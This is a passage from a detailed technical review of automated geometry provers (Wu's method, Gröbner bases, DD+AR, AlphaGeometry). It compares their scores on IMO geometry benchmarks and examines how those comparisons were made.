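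Statements about order are harder to handle. The lecture slides *Geometric theorem proving* explain that a geometry in which one point can lie between two others corresponds to a number system with an order. The complex numbers have no suitable order, because a square is never negative in an ordered number system and i² = −1. "Between", "inside" and "on the same side" therefore have no equivalent in equations over the complex numbers. The equation x = s² expresses x ≥ 0 over the real numbers, but it places no restriction on x over the complex numbers, where every number is a square.

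An algebraic prover therefore cannot distinguish the bisector inside an angle from the one outside it, or an incentre from an excentre. Where the difference matters, someone has to weaken the statement, as Trinh did with the 2002 problem, or find a construction that gives only the right point.

### Why the calculation becomes so large

Each step of pseudo-division multiplies the current polynomial by a leading coefficient. If the polynomial has 100 terms and the coefficient has ten, the product can have 1,000 terms before any cancel. The next division starts from this larger polynomial. In the square example, the polynomials don't grow this way because the leading coefficients are all 1.

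An olympiad problem can produce much larger polynomials. Sun, Ye and Deng (2026), in *Quantum automated theorem proving*, worked through Problem 1 from the 2008 IMO. Three circles cut the sides of a triangle at six points, and the problem is to prove that these points lie on one circle. After placing A at the origin and B on an axis, they obtained 16 triangular hypotheses, with variables numbered up to x22. They then divided one equation of the conclusion by the hypotheses, starting with x22. The largest remainder had 16,172 terms, and the final remainder was zero.

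Provers in the 1980s already handled polynomials of this size. Dongming Wang proved a theorem about two families of lines, the Pappus and Leisenring lines, that he believed to be new. Its hypotheses were 30 polynomials in 36 variables, and the largest polynomial in the calculation had 10,980 terms. The proof took about 14 hours of processor time on an IBM 4341. Wang's proof of the Apollonian circle theorem, which he counted among the hardest theorems that Chou had proved, produced no polynomial with more than 1,044 terms and ran on a small HP 1000.

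Wu's method dates from 1978, but computers of the time would have struggled with a polynomial of 16,172 terms, so the method may not have been able to solve the same olympiad problems then. Chou's total of 512 proved theorems doesn't give a success rate, because it leaves out any that his program tried and failed to prove, whereas results on a fixed set of problems such as IMO-AG-30 include the failures.

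In the worst case, the computation Wu's method needs grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The bound for Gröbner bases is worse, since the degrees of their polynomials can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables. Most geometry theorems are far easier than these worst cases, but the bounds explain why doubling the time limit may let a prover solve only a few more problems.

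The choice of coordinates can affect the difficulty of a proof as much as the computer does. Marić and colleagues use the example of the theorem that the line joining the midpoints of two sides of a triangle is parallel to the third side. With general coordinates for the three corners, the proof needs four hypotheses in ten variables. If the third side lies on the horizontal axis, both midpoints are at half the height of the opposite corner, so the line joining them is clearly horizontal too.

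The order of the variables also matters. Provers usually follow the order of construction, so that each new point depends only on earlier ones. Even then, someone has to decide which coordinate of a partly free point is the free one. For example, a point on a vertical line can have any height, but its horizontal coordinate is fixed. Marić and colleagues warn that, with the simple form of Wu's method, the choice of axis can determine whether a proof succeeds. Maplesoft, which makes the algebra program Maple, concludes on its page about geometry proving that the method is "not automatic", because encoding a problem efficiently often takes intuition.

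Sun and colleagues hope that quantum computers will reduce the computation required. Their design represents a polynomial by its values at many points instead of by a list of terms, which would speed up the final check that a remainder is zero. Wang and colleagues ran the four divisions of the square proof on a quantum processor, using 21 qubits for the first. Conventional computers prepared the polynomial values and rebuilt the result between divisions, and the experiment showed no speed advantage.

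### Why a contestant would not write this proof

A contestant could prove the square theorem in two sentences. A and C are each equally far from B and D. They therefore both lie on the perpendicular bisector of BD, which makes AC perpendicular to BD. This proof never uses the right angles of the square, so it also works for any rhombus. Wu's method produces a correct identity for the square, but that identity doesn't show that the theorem holds for every rhombus.

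Contestants may use coordinates, and some do, but they work by hand and so look for coordinates that keep the calculation short. No contestant could write out a polynomial with 16,172 terms in an hour and a half, and no jury could check it by eye. A computer can do both, and Marić and colleagues mention earlier work that used the proof assistant Coq to verify results from both Wu's method and Gröbner bases.

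The non-degeneracy conditions are a more serious difference. A contestant who proved Simson's theorem for every triangle except those with a right angle at B would have missed a case. An algebraic prover can cover that case by adding the right angle as a hypothesis and running again, but a benchmark that counts the first zero remainder as a solution does not require the second run.

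## How deductive databases and angle chasing prove theorems

The deductive database that Chou, Gao and Zhang described in 2000 applies rules of the form "if X, then Y" to its list of facts until the list stops growing. The final list is called the deductive closure, and the program has proved the theorem if the conclusion is on it.

Trinh and colleagues count 75 rules in the original set. The facts are simple enough to store in ordinary database software, and Baeta and Quaresma built their 2023 version of the method on an SQL library.

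### A proof, rule by rule

Let ABC be a triangle. E is the foot of the perpendicular from B to AC, and F is the foot of the perpendicular from C to AB. We can prove that AE/AB = EF/BC in five steps, using rules of the kind listed in *Newclid*.

| Step | New fact | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∠BEC = ∠BFC | All right angles are equal. |
| 2 | B, C, E and F lie on one circle. | If two points see a segment at equal angles, they lie on one circle with its ends. |
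| 3 | ∠FEC = ∠FBC | Points on a circle see the same chord at equal angles. |
| 4 | Triangles AEF and ABC are similar. | Triangles with two pairs of equal angles are similar. |
| 5 | AE/AB = EF/BC | Similar triangles have proportional sides. |

Step 4 works because E lies on AC and F lies on AB. Triangles AEF and ABC therefore share the angle at A, and by step 3 the angle at E in AEF equals the angle at B in ABC.

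Step 3 would be wrong with angles as schools teach them. If A is at (1, 3), B at (0, 0) and C at (4, 0), angle FEC is about 108.4 degrees and angle FBC about 71.6 degrees, so they add up to 180 degrees instead of being equal. The program uses full angles, which measure the counterclockwise turn from one line to another and ignore multiples of 180 degrees. The turns from line EF to line EC and from line BF to line BC are both about 108.4 degrees. One rule then covers every order of the four points around the circle, while ordinary angles require two.

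In 1996 Chou, Gao and Zhang published a separate prover based on this idea, the full-angle method. It writes the conclusion as a sum of full angles and tries to reduce the sum to zero.

Even for this small figure, the closure contains facts that the proof does not need, such as the similarity of triangles ABE and ACF. So the program records which facts produced each new one. Once it derives the conclusion, it traces these links back to the premises and discards everything else. This traceback revealed that AlphaGeometry's proof of the 2004 problem did not need the midpoint.

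### What the drawing is for

Some rules have conditions that no fact on the list can establish. Step 2 requires that the four points do not all lie on one line. Step 4 requires a triangle whose vertices do not lie on one line, and it also depends on orientation. In the example, A, B, C run counterclockwise and A, E, F run clockwise, so the program must use the mirror-image version of the similarity rule.

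The program checks such conditions numerically in a drawing. To make the drawing, it gives every point coordinates that fit the construction, choosing the free ones at random. It also checks that the conclusion holds in the drawing, and tries new coordinates if it does not. Trying new coordinates can compensate for a requirement that the formal language cannot express, such as a point lying inside a triangle. Newclid stops after 10,000 attempts, whereas the original AlphaGeometry code could run forever if the conclusion was false.

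Even if a point appears to lie on a line in the drawing, the engine must derive that fact through a chain of rules before adding it to the list. But the drawing affects which proofs the engine finds, and a proof may hold only for figures arranged in the same way. *Newclid* gives an example from AlphaGeometry's published proof of Problem 2 from 2009. The proof adds a point where two circles cross, and the program picked one of the two crossings at random without recording which. Two steps of the proof are false for the other crossing. Newclid turns the orientation checks hidden in the code of AlphaGeometry's engine into explicit conditions that appear in the finished proof.

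The same team argued that engines of this type could not decide Problem 6 from 2008 or Problem 3 from 2021, because the facts they record also fit figures in which the conclusion is false. AlphaGeometry2 later solved both. Its proofs can cite orientation and other conditions read from the drawing, which may supply the missing information.

### Small rules and large theorems

To strengthen its deductive database, the Newclid team added six well-known theorems, including Pappus's theorem and Simson's theorem. This shortened some proofs, but the engine solved no additional problems in IMO-AG-30.

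Testing the engine on very simple figures was more useful. The tests showed that AlphaGeometry's rules did not link a midpoint to the ratio 1:2. The rules also lacked the fact that when a further point is found to lie on a circle, it is as far from the centre as the other points on the circle. After the team added a few such rules, Newclid could prove all of Problem 1 from 2008 using points added by a person. The original rules failed even with those points. The engine can often do without a large theorem by taking more steps, but a missing basic fact can block every route to the conclusion.

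### Turning angles into linear equations

Contestants often solve geometry problems by angle chasing, which means adding and subtracting known angles to find the one they need. In the triangle above, angles ABE and ACF are equal because each is 90 degrees minus the angle at A. The deductive database from 2000 had only a few rules for such arithmetic. One rule adds two pairs of equal neighbouring angles, but a different combination would need another rule.

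AlphaGeometry's algebraic reasoning module (AR) replaces these rules with a general calculation. It treats the direction of each line as an unknown, written here as dir(AB), and measures it from the horizontal in degrees, ignoring multiples of 180. An angle is then the difference between two directions. The two perpendiculars in the example give

dir(AC) − dir(BE) = 90 and dir(CF) − dir(AB) = 90.

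The left sides must be equal, and rearranging them gives

dir(AB) − dir(BE) = dir(CF) − dir(AC).

So the angle between AB and BE equals the angle between AC and CF, which the program found without using a circle or similar triangles.

Equations between ratios aren't linear, so AR first takes logarithms. This turns AB/CD = EF/GH into log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH, which has the same form as an equation between angles. For distances, the unknowns are the positions of points along a line, and a length is the difference between two positions. AR also includes constants, so it can use facts such as "this angle is 90 degrees" or "this ratio is 5:12".

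All these equations go into a table with one column for each unknown and one row for each equation. Trinh and colleagues illustrate the method with three equations in five unknowns.

| Equation | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a − b = b − c | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d − c = a − d | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| b − c = c − e | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

Gaussian elimination, the standard way of solving linear equations, adds and subtracts multiples of rows until each of the first three columns has a single 1 and otherwise zeros. The result is

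- a = 1.5d − 0.5e
- b = d
- c = 0.5d + 0.5e

The middle line is an equality that does not appear among the three equations. Adding the first two rows by hand also gives it, in the form −2b + 2d = 0. This derivation does not use the third equation. AR runs a second calculation to find the smallest set of equations needed for each result, which keeps unnecessary equations out of the proof.

Dividing by two in the last step is safe for lengths but needs a check for directions, because 2b and 2d can agree up to a multiple of 180 degrees even when b and d are perpendicular, as the two bisectors of an angle are. The drawing shows whether b and d are equal or perpendicular.

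After the elimination, AR searches the results for equal unknowns and equal differences, and passes them to the deductive database as new facts. The database applies its rules and returns any new equalities to AR. If it proves that AB is parallel to CD, for example, AR adds a row setting their directions equal. The two modules alternate until neither finds anything new, which usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes.

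This combination, DD+AR, still has large gaps. Logarithms turn products into sums but don't help with a sum of squares, so AlphaGeometry's engine could not use Pythagoras's theorem. Wu's method handles that theorem easily because it is a polynomial equation. But an angle chase that takes DD+AR a few subtractions can produce very large polynomials in Wu's method, so the two approaches would plausibly solve different problems.

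### Scores without added points

The following scores on IMO-AG-30 are for engines that use only the points in the translated problem. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes TongGeometry, a Chinese system built to invent olympiad problems as well as solve them.

| Engine | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full-angle method | 2 |
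| Deductive database (DD) | 7 |
| AlphaGeometry's DD+AR | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry2's rebuilt engine | 15 |
| TongGeometry's engine | 18 |

Adding AR doubled the deductive database's score, which suggests that the database's main weakness was angle chasing and similar arithmetic. DD+AR solves 14 problems, close to the average contestant's 15.2, and TongGeometry's engine scores above that average.

AlphaGeometry2's engine solves only one more problem than the first version's, although it is more than 300 times faster. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* explains the speedup. The old engine took each rule and searched for combinations of points that fitted it. Comparing two triangles involves six points, and in the worst case the number of candidates grew with the eighth power of the number of points, reaching about 26 billion for a figure with 20 points.

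The new engine goes through the triangles one at a time, of which twenty points form only 1,140, and labels each one's shape using its known angles and ratios. Two triangles with the same label are similar, so the engine doesn't have to compare every pair. It finds points on a common circle similarly, by labelling each combination of a point and a segment with the angle the segment subtends at that point. If two points have the same label for the same segment, they lie on one circle with the segment's endpoints. The team also rewrote the Gaussian elimination in C++.

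On 25 IMO problems that neither engine could solve without added points, the average running time fell from about 1,180 seconds with the old engine to 3.4 seconds with the new one. The old engine had therefore deduced every fact it could on all 25 problems, and more speed would not have helped it solve them. Wu's method, by contrast, may solve more problems on a better computer.

The team had also aimed for roughly the same logical strength as before. The one major addition was to let two names refer to the same point. Suppose lines a and b meet at X, and the task is to prove that X lies on a certain circle. It may be easier to start with a point X′ where line a meets the circle, and prove that X′ also lies on b. Two different lines meet only once, so X and X′ are the same point, and X lies on the circle. The old engine could not make this argument because it required all points to be distinct.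 But X′ is an added point, so the new ability contributes little to a test without added points. The paper attributes the small gain in strength to differences in implementation, such as a more general theorem about angles at a circle's centre.

Two other groups rebuilt the engine and also solved 15 problems. Newclid's version has extra basic rules. The engine in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* is about 24 times faster than AlphaGeometry's, cutting the average time per problem from 42.8 seconds to 1.75. Three separate rebuilds with the same score suggest that rules of this kind can solve only about 15 of these 30 translated problems. Speed matters much more once a program adds points to the diagram, because it may run the engine thousands of times on a single problem.

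TongGeometry's 18 is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues report that they redesigned the deductive database and used no separate algebraic module. Their sample proof of a 2024 IMO problem combines equal angles into new ones, so their rules evidently cover some of what AR does. Their engine also did better on 225 other olympiad problems, solving 101 while AlphaGeometry's DD+AR solved 74. However, they translated the problems into their own language, and a translation can make a problem easier by naming a useful point, such as the centre of a circle. They have not published enough detail to show how much of the gain came from better rules.

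### How old DD+AR is

The deductive database in DD+AR dates from 2000, but AR first appeared in the AlphaGeometry paper of January 2024, and *Newclid* calls it one of the AlphaGeometry team's main contributions. Papers often group DD+AR with Wu's method as "symbolic" or "classical" AI, which can make the whole system sound decades old.

AR had forerunners. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier procedure that discovered theorems about angles in a similar way. They also cite GeoLogic, a graphical proof assistant that used Gaussian elimination for angles and ratios. They extended GeoLogic's approach to distances and numerical constants, and connected it to a deductive database. iGeoTutor, another earlier program, used a general-purpose solver for arithmetic but did not manipulate equations algebraically.

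Somebody could probably have built DD+AR in 2000, since Gaussian elimination is much older than computers, but nobody is known to have done so. Its score of 14 comes from the same paper as AlphaGeometry's 25. A baseline for the field before AlphaGeometry should include only programs that existed then, and the best such score in the table is the deductive database's seven. That score comes from modern computers, but older ones could probably have matched it given more time, because the method needs little computation.

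Sinha and colleagues solved 21 problems by running Wu's method, which dates from 1978, alongside DD+AR, which was then three months old. Their score is a fair baseline for judging what AlphaGeometry's neural network added, because neither method uses one, but it does not show what geometry programs could do before 2024. Adding AR to the deductive database solved seven more problems, which was a real advance in 2024, but machine learning played no part in it.

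## Wu's method run again: from ten problems to fifteen

DD+AR is too new to show what geometry programs could do before AlphaGeometry, so the main comparison is with Wu's method, which solved ten of the 30 problems. The Gröbner basis method solved four. Trinh and colleagues gave few details about the Wu score. They used an existing implementation, citing the JGEX paper, and counted a problem as solved if the program decided it within 48 hours. Extra processors would not have helped either method, since each works through a fixed sequence of steps.

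Five days after the paper came out, Julien Narboux, a specialist in geometry provers, asked in the Lean community's discussion of AlphaGeometry which implementation the team had used. He thought the choice might matter because software for calculating with polynomials had improved so much. Junyan Xu, another participant, answered by tracing the citation to JGEX.

JGEX was an old program by then. Kovács and Vujic (2024), in *Open Source Prover in the Attic*, examined its 108,000 lines of Java and found few comments, some minor bugs and no full documentation. The original developers had made their last change, a very small one, in July 2018, and the code needed adjustments to compile on the newest version of Java. Its Gröbner basis prover also lacked the large speedups since made in other programs, such as the algebra system inside GeoGebra, a program for drawing geometric figures. The score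 of four for Gröbner bases is therefore probably well below what the method could do in 2024.

### The rerun on a laptop

In April 2024 Sinha and colleagues ran Wu's method in JGEX on the same 30 problems. They translated 26 of them into JGEX's format by hand and checked for several that the program had generated the right equations. They could not translate the other four because JGEX had no suitable constructions. They ran the 26 on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, with a five-minute limit per problem.

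Wu's method solved 15 of the 26 problems it could attempt. Fourteen of these took less than five seconds each, and Problem 4 from 2015 took three minutes. On the other 11, the laptop ran out of memory before the five-minute limit, so more time would not have raised the score, though more memory might have.

The team published its translations as *simplegeometry*, under the name of the Tübingen research group Bethgelab. Anyone with JGEX can open one of the files, press "Run" and see whether the proof succeeds. Later researchers have accepted the new figures. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* lists Wu's method at 15, without mentioning the earlier score of ten.

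### Why ten became fifteen

Nobody has published an explanation of the difference. Sinha and colleagues report the increase from ten problems to fifteen but do not say which of their choices produced it, and Trinh and colleagues do not describe how they entered their problems into JGEX.

The time limit cannot explain the difference, because the run that solved fewer problems had a limit 576 times as long. A shortage of memory could explain it only if the first team's computer had less memory than an ordinary laptop, which seems unlikely for a group at Google.

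The translation is a more likely cause. Marić and colleagues explain that JGEX creates its polynomials one object at a time, as the user draws the figure. Two people who draw the same figure in different orders can therefore give the prover different systems of equations, and one may be much harder than the other. Sinha's team wrote each problem specifically for JGEX. Trinh's team already had the problems in AlphaGeometry's language, and if they converted them mechanically, some of the translations may have been poorly suited to Wu's method.

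The two teams may also have used different versions of the program. Sinha and colleagues cite both the original description of JGEX and Kovács and Vujic, who maintain an updated copy. Implementations of Wu's method can differ in speed. Marić and colleagues timed the final division in JGEX and in their own OpenGeoProver on ten theorems. On the butterfly theorem, JGEX took 1,745 milliseconds and OpenGeoProver took 289. They warned that the test was too small to be conclusive. A factor of six would matter little anyway, since 14 of the 15 solved problems took only seconds.

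Poor documentation could also have contributed. In *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, Genevaux and Frieder argue that mismatches between documentation and software can limit which problems people manage to express, and so bias a benchmark unnoticed. Their case study is the JGEX language as Newclid implements it, but users of the original program also have to find out by trial what it accepts.

Whatever the cause, the January 2024 score of ten for Wu's method was too low. Fifteen may also be too low, because the rerun did not attempt four of the unsolved problems and ran out of memory on a laptop for the other 11.

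### Which problems each prover solves

Sinha and colleagues also combined Wu's method with other provers. They ran two provers side by side, stopping when either one solved the problem. Wu's method and DD+AR together solved 21 problems. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry together solved 27, because Wu's method proved two of the five problems AlphaGeometry had missed (2021 P3 and the second half of 2008 P1).

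The overlaps follow from these totals. AlphaGeometry solved 25 problems and Wu's method 15, but together they solved only 27 different problems, so they have 25 + 15 − 27 = 13 in common. The same calculation for DD+AR and Wu's method gives 14 + 15 − 21 = 8. AlphaGeometry solves everything that DD+AR solves, since it starts by running DD+AR. The 30 problems therefore divide as follows.

| Solved by | Problems |
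|---|---|
| DD+AR and Wu's method | 8 |
| DD+AR but not Wu's method | 6 |
| Wu's method, and AlphaGeometry with added points | 5 |
| AlphaGeometry with added points only | 6 |
| Wu's method only | 2 |
| None of them | 3 |

AlphaGeometry's language model raised the number of problems DD+AR solved from 14 to 25. Wu's method solves five of the 11 additional problems without adding any points to the diagram. Only the other six required the neural network in this comparison.

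The table also shows that whether one of the two older approaches solves a problem has little to do with whether the other does. Wu's method solves half of the 30 problems, so if its successes were independent of DD+AR's, we would expect it to solve seven of the 14 problems that DD+AR solves, and it solves eight. Wu's method is only slightly more likely than average to fail on a problem that DD+AR fails on, which is why the combination does so much better than either prover alone.

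AlphaGeometry missed two problems that Wu's method solved. The Newclid team traced the difficulty in both to the symbolic engine, so a better language model would probably not have been enough. The team also argued that the engine's facts about 2021 P3 do not determine whether the conclusion holds. If so, the JGEX version must have described the figure more precisely, and the proof is partly due to the translation.

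### Is it fair to combine two provers?

A few days after the rerun appeared, a user of the programming site Codeforces objected to how people were presenting it. In *AI outperforms IMO gold medalists in geometry*, Guuber (2024) pointed out that AlphaGeometry plus an algebraic method could not have scored lower than AlphaGeometry alone. Guuber was also not surprised that algebra can solve some problems that are hard to solve by geometric reasoning, and saw no evidence of a new AI capability.

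The first point is correct, and it applies to any pair of provers. But a prover that fails reports no proof, so the user never has to guess which of two conflicting answers to believe. AlphaGeometry also tries many sets of added points in parallel and stops when one works. Adding Wu's method takes little extra computation, at most five minutes on a laptop.

Guuber's second point is a stronger objection to the score of 27 than to the score of 21. The 27 comes from adding an old program to a new one, so it is a poor measure of progress in AI. The 21 measures how many of these problems a computer can solve without a neural network, and for that it doesn't matter whether the solver is one program or two.

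Sinha and colleagues overstated how far their score of 21 exceeded earlier results from systems without neural networks. They wrote that it beat all traditional methods by six problems, and that to their knowledge no other symbolic system scored above the average contestant's 15.2. But Trinh and colleagues had already reported a score of 18 for one such system, DD+AR with hand-written rules for adding points, so the margin was three problems. That system did use far more computing power, with 250 parallel workers running for an hour and a half.

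Wu's method could also run alongside this stronger system. The hand-written rules add four problems to the 14 that DD+AR solves, and Wu's method adds seven. Together, the three would solve between 21 and 25 problems, depending on how many problems the rules and Wu's method both add. The upper figure would equal AlphaGeometry's score.

### Are the gaps larger than chance?

With only 30 problems, the difference of four between AlphaGeometry and the combination of Wu's method with DD+AR could be luck. A simple way to check is to look only at the problems that one of them solved and the other missed. There are eight of these, of which AlphaGeometry solved six and the combination solved two.

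Suppose each of the eight had been equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. There is one way for the weaker side to win none of them, eight ways to win one, and 28 ways to win two. The chance of a split at least as uneven as six to two, in either direction, is therefore

2 × (1 + 8 + 28) / 2⁸ = 0.29.

A difference this large would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time. AlphaGeometry's lead over Wu's method alone is harder to put down to luck. They disagree on 14 problems, which split 12 to two, and the same calculation gives

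2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ = 0.013.

The original comparison of 25 with ten looks stronger still. We can't calculate its exact probability without knowing which ten problems Wu's method solved in that run. But even if they included all five that AlphaGeometry missed, the split would have been 20 to five, which has a probability of about 0.004. The evidence that AlphaGeometry was better than the older methods goes from very strong to weak as the baseline rises from ten to 21.

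These probabilities need careful interpretation because the 30 problems are not a random sample. They include nearly every IMO geometry problem from 2000 to 2022 that AlphaGeometry's language could express. AlphaGeometry solved four more of the 30 than the combination did. That difference is an exact count, so it doesn't depend on a statistical test.

The test is relevant to predicting results on other problems, such as those of future olympiads. For that purpose, it treats the 30 as a random sample from a large supply of similar problems, which is only roughly true. Four of the entries are halves of two original problems, so their results are probably related. The IMO jury also chooses problems deliberately. In a 2019 discussion, Miroslav Olšák, who later joined the AlphaGeometry2 team, remarked that the jury should be trying to prevent any single method within human reach from solving a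 large share of the geometry problems. If juries adapt to the methods contestants learn, future problems may differ from past ones in ways that no test on the old problems can detect.

The test also does not account for errors in the scores. Two teams ran the same method in the same program on the same problems, and their scores differed by five, more than the gap of four between AlphaGeometry and the combined baseline. Apart from luck in the choice of problems, a better translation, a computer with more memory or a few extra rules could plausibly change which of the two scores higher.

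### Silver and gold

The title of the rerun claims that Wu's method can help symbolic AI "rival silver medalists". A score of 21 is just below the midpoint between the bronze average of 19.3 and the silver average of 22.9. Later in the paper, Sinha and colleagues describe the combination as "approaching" a silver medallist, which fits the numbers better. But they kept the stronger wording in the title of the workshop version, *Wu's Method Boosts Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024), and removed the word "can".

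They also described the combination of Wu's method and AlphaGeometry as the first AI method to outperform an IMO gold medallist, because it solved 27 of the 30 problems, above the gold medallists' average of 25.9. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* disputes this claim because the 30 problems are only a subset of the IMO's problems.

The scores on the larger set of 50 problems illustrate the objection. AlphaGeometry solved 27 of them, and Wu's method is known to solve at least two more, for a total of at least 29. For the combined total to pass the gold medallists' average of 40.9, Wu's method would also have to solve 12 of the 18 problems that AlphaGeometry failed among those added to the original 30. Wu's method solved half of the original 30, so solving two thirds of this harder group would be surprising. However, nobody has published a run on all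 50, and Wu's method might handle some of the problems that AlphaGeometry's language could not express.

Sinha and colleagues used the test set and the medallists' averages that DeepMind's team had published three months earlier, rather than choosing the subset themselves.

### Proofs that nobody can read

Trinh and colleagues present readable proofs as one of AlphaGeometry's main advantages. Evan Chen, an olympiad coach whom DeepMind quoted in its announcement, contrasted them with "pages and pages of tedious algebra calculation", which is what Wu's method produces. Some people doubt that Wu's method belongs in a comparison of AI systems. In the 2019 discussion, the mathematician Patrick Massot wondered whether a brute-force proof by Gröbner bases "really counts as AI".

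Sinha and colleagues replied that reasoning like a human is different from having general intelligence, and that researchers should not dismiss Wu's method merely because people can't read its proofs. IMO practice partly supports them. The AlphaGeometry2 team notes that many contestants can reliably solve even very hard geometry problems by calculation, using complex numbers, trigonometry or special coordinates. Juries accept such solutions if they are correct.

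How much readability matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. A teacher looking for a program that explains geometry would prefer AlphaGeometry even if Wu's method solved more problems. Someone who wants to know when computers became able to solve olympiad problems should count every valid proof, however long. The scores of 10 and 25 both measure the ability to solve problems, because clarity earned no points in either run.

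### A thesis from 2004

Gröbner bases, another algebraic method, did well on IMO problems before Wu's method did. Peter Novotný applied them to 17 IMO problems from 1984 to 2003 in his 2004 master's thesis, which is in Slovak. Olšák asked him about the work and posted the results on the Lean community's chat, in the thread *geometry problems* (Commelin, 2019). Olšák's summary does not mention how long the proofs took or what computer Novotný used, though it must have been one available in 2004.

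At first Novotný proved none of the 17 problems. After he added conditions by hand to exclude degenerate figures, he proved 11, including 2000 P1 and 2003 P4, both later included in IMO-AG-30. For 2003 P4 he proved both directions of the "if and only if" statement, whereas AlphaGeometry's translation kept only one. He failed on the other six, including 2000 P6 and 2002 P2, which are also in IMO-AG-30.

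The conditions a person adds to a problem are usually part of what it means, even though its wording leaves them out. *MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example. The team used a language model to translate 43 IMO geometry problems into Lean, and 14 of the resulting statements were false, typically because a condition about degenerate figures or the order of points was missing. In 2007 P2, for instance, the translation allowed a "parallelogram" with all its corners on one line. Once experts had repaired the 14 statements, the team's program proved them all. Adding such conditions corrects the translation and doesn't tell the prover how to find the proof, but someone has to notice which ones are missing.

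Novotný's success rate of 65% is higher than the 50% that Wu's method achieved in 2024, but the two are hard to compare. The IMO sets about two geometry problems a year, so he must have left out roughly half of the problems from his 20-year period, and he may have chosen the ones that looked suitable for algebra. His thesis still shows that a student could settle a substantial number of IMO geometry problems by computer 20 years before AlphaGeometry.

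The AlphaGeometry team knew about the result. In February 2020, Trinh asked in the same online thread where he could find a write-up, and others replied with links to the thesis. Four years later, the team's own run of the Gröbner basis method solved four out of 30 problems. Judging by the thesis, handling degenerate cases carefully would have raised that number.

### The 231 easier problems

Trinh and colleagues also tested their provers on 231 easier problems from the JGEX collection. A few are famously difficult, such as Morley's theorem about the lines that trisect a triangle's angles.

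| Prover | Share solved | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's method | 75% | 173 |
| DD+AR with hand-written rules for adding points | 92.2% | 213 |
| AlphaGeometry | 98.7% | 228 |

The methods rank in the same order as on the IMO problems. With so many problems, chance is also a poor explanation for AlphaGeometry's lead over the hand-written rules. Even if the hand-written rules had solved all three problems that AlphaGeometry missed, the problems on which the two disagreed would have split 18 to three, and a split at least that uneven has a probability of about 0.0015 by chance.

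Besides luck, AlphaGeometry's training data could have favoured it here. The data included nearly 20 of these problems, and AlphaGeometry solved only 15 more than the hand-written rules did. Many of the overlapping problems are probably well-known theorems that both systems could prove anyway, so the overlap could explain part of the lead but is unlikely to explain all of it.

The 75% for Wu's method is the least certain figure in the table. Problems from JGEX's own collection should have been easy to express in it, yet its Wu prover failed on about 58. Some of these may have been too large. But the figure comes from the same team and implementation as the score of ten on the IMO problems, and Sinha and colleagues did not repeat this larger test. If the first run underestimated Wu's method on the IMO problems, the larger test may have underestimated it too.

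## Auxiliary points: neural network, written rules and random choice

Wu's method and DD+AR together solve 21 of the 30 problems without adding a point to any figure. AlphaGeometry solved 25 by adding points that a neural network chose. How much the network contributes depends on how well a program can do by choosing points in a simpler way.

### Why an engine gets stuck

In AlphaGeometry's simplest example, a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. A rule-based engine can compare two triangles and conclude that their angles match if their sides do. But this figure has only one triangle, so the engine has nothing to compare and stops. Adding D, the midpoint of BC, creates two triangles, ABD and ACD. AB equals AC by assumption, BD equals CD because D is the midpoint, and the triangles share side AD, so their angles match, including those at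 B and C.

The example is simplified, since AlphaGeometry's real engine has this theorem among its rules, but harder problems stop the engine for the same reason. Its rules only add facts about points already in the figure and never create new points. In their review of the field, *AI for Mathematics*, Ju and Dong (2026) note that pure deduction cannot introduce new objects, however long it runs.

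Trying every possible point is not practical. In a figure with ten points, no three of them on a line, there are 45 midpoints, 90 ways to reflect one point in another, and 360 perpendiculars from a point to a line through two others. These three constructions give 495 candidates, and there are about 20 million ways to choose three of them. If the engine takes two seconds per figure, one processor would need more than a year to test them all.

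### Written rules before AlphaGeometry

Older programs used written rules to narrow the choice of auxiliary points. Chou's group supplied 18 for its deductive database. When OA and OB are equal and perpendicular, for example, one rule extends AO beyond O to a point C with OC = OA. O is then the centre of a circle through A, B and C, so the engine can apply its theorems about circles.

Trinh and colleagues tested these rules on IMO-AG-30 with the old deductive database and again with their own engine. They also gave GPT-4 detailed instructions and examples of the engine's language, then asked it to suggest points.

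| Engine | Source of added points | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| DD | None | 7 |
| DD | Written rules | 9 |
| DD+AR | None | 14 |
| DD+AR | GPT-4 | 15 |
| DD+AR | Written rules | 18 |
| DD+AR | AlphaGeometry's network | 25 |

The score of 18 came from 250 parallel workers, each testing different sets of suggested points. The last two rows use the same engine and similar computing power, so the gap of seven problems is the best evidence in the original paper for the value of the network. But the comparison is with only one set of written rules, and better rules might have closed the gap.

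### How the network learned to add points

Few olympiad proofs exist in a form that a program can read, so the team generated its own training data. It generated nearly a billion random figures and ran the symbolic engine on each one to deduce facts about it. This took 72 hours on 100,000 processors and produced about 500 million theorems with proofs, or 100 million after the team removed duplicates.

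A further step found the auxiliary points in these proofs. Suppose a random figure contains a triangle ABC, the feet D and E of two of its altitudes, and the point H where those altitudes meet. The engine proves that HA is perpendicular to BC, and its proof uses D and E. But the theorem can be stated without them, because the directions of the two altitudes are enough to fix H. The program therefore moves D and E from the problem statement into the proof as auxiliary points. It then deletes them in every combination, rerunning the engine each time, to check that the proof needs the ones it keeps.

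None of the theorems came from a human problem or solution. Most were easy by olympiad standards, and only about 0.05% had proofs longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof on the test set.

The network is a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, with 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of 757 symbols. It reads each training example as a line of text containing the premises, the conclusion and the proof, and learns to predict the next symbol. The team first trained it on all 100 million examples (pretraining), then continued training it on only the nine million with auxiliary points (fine-tuning).

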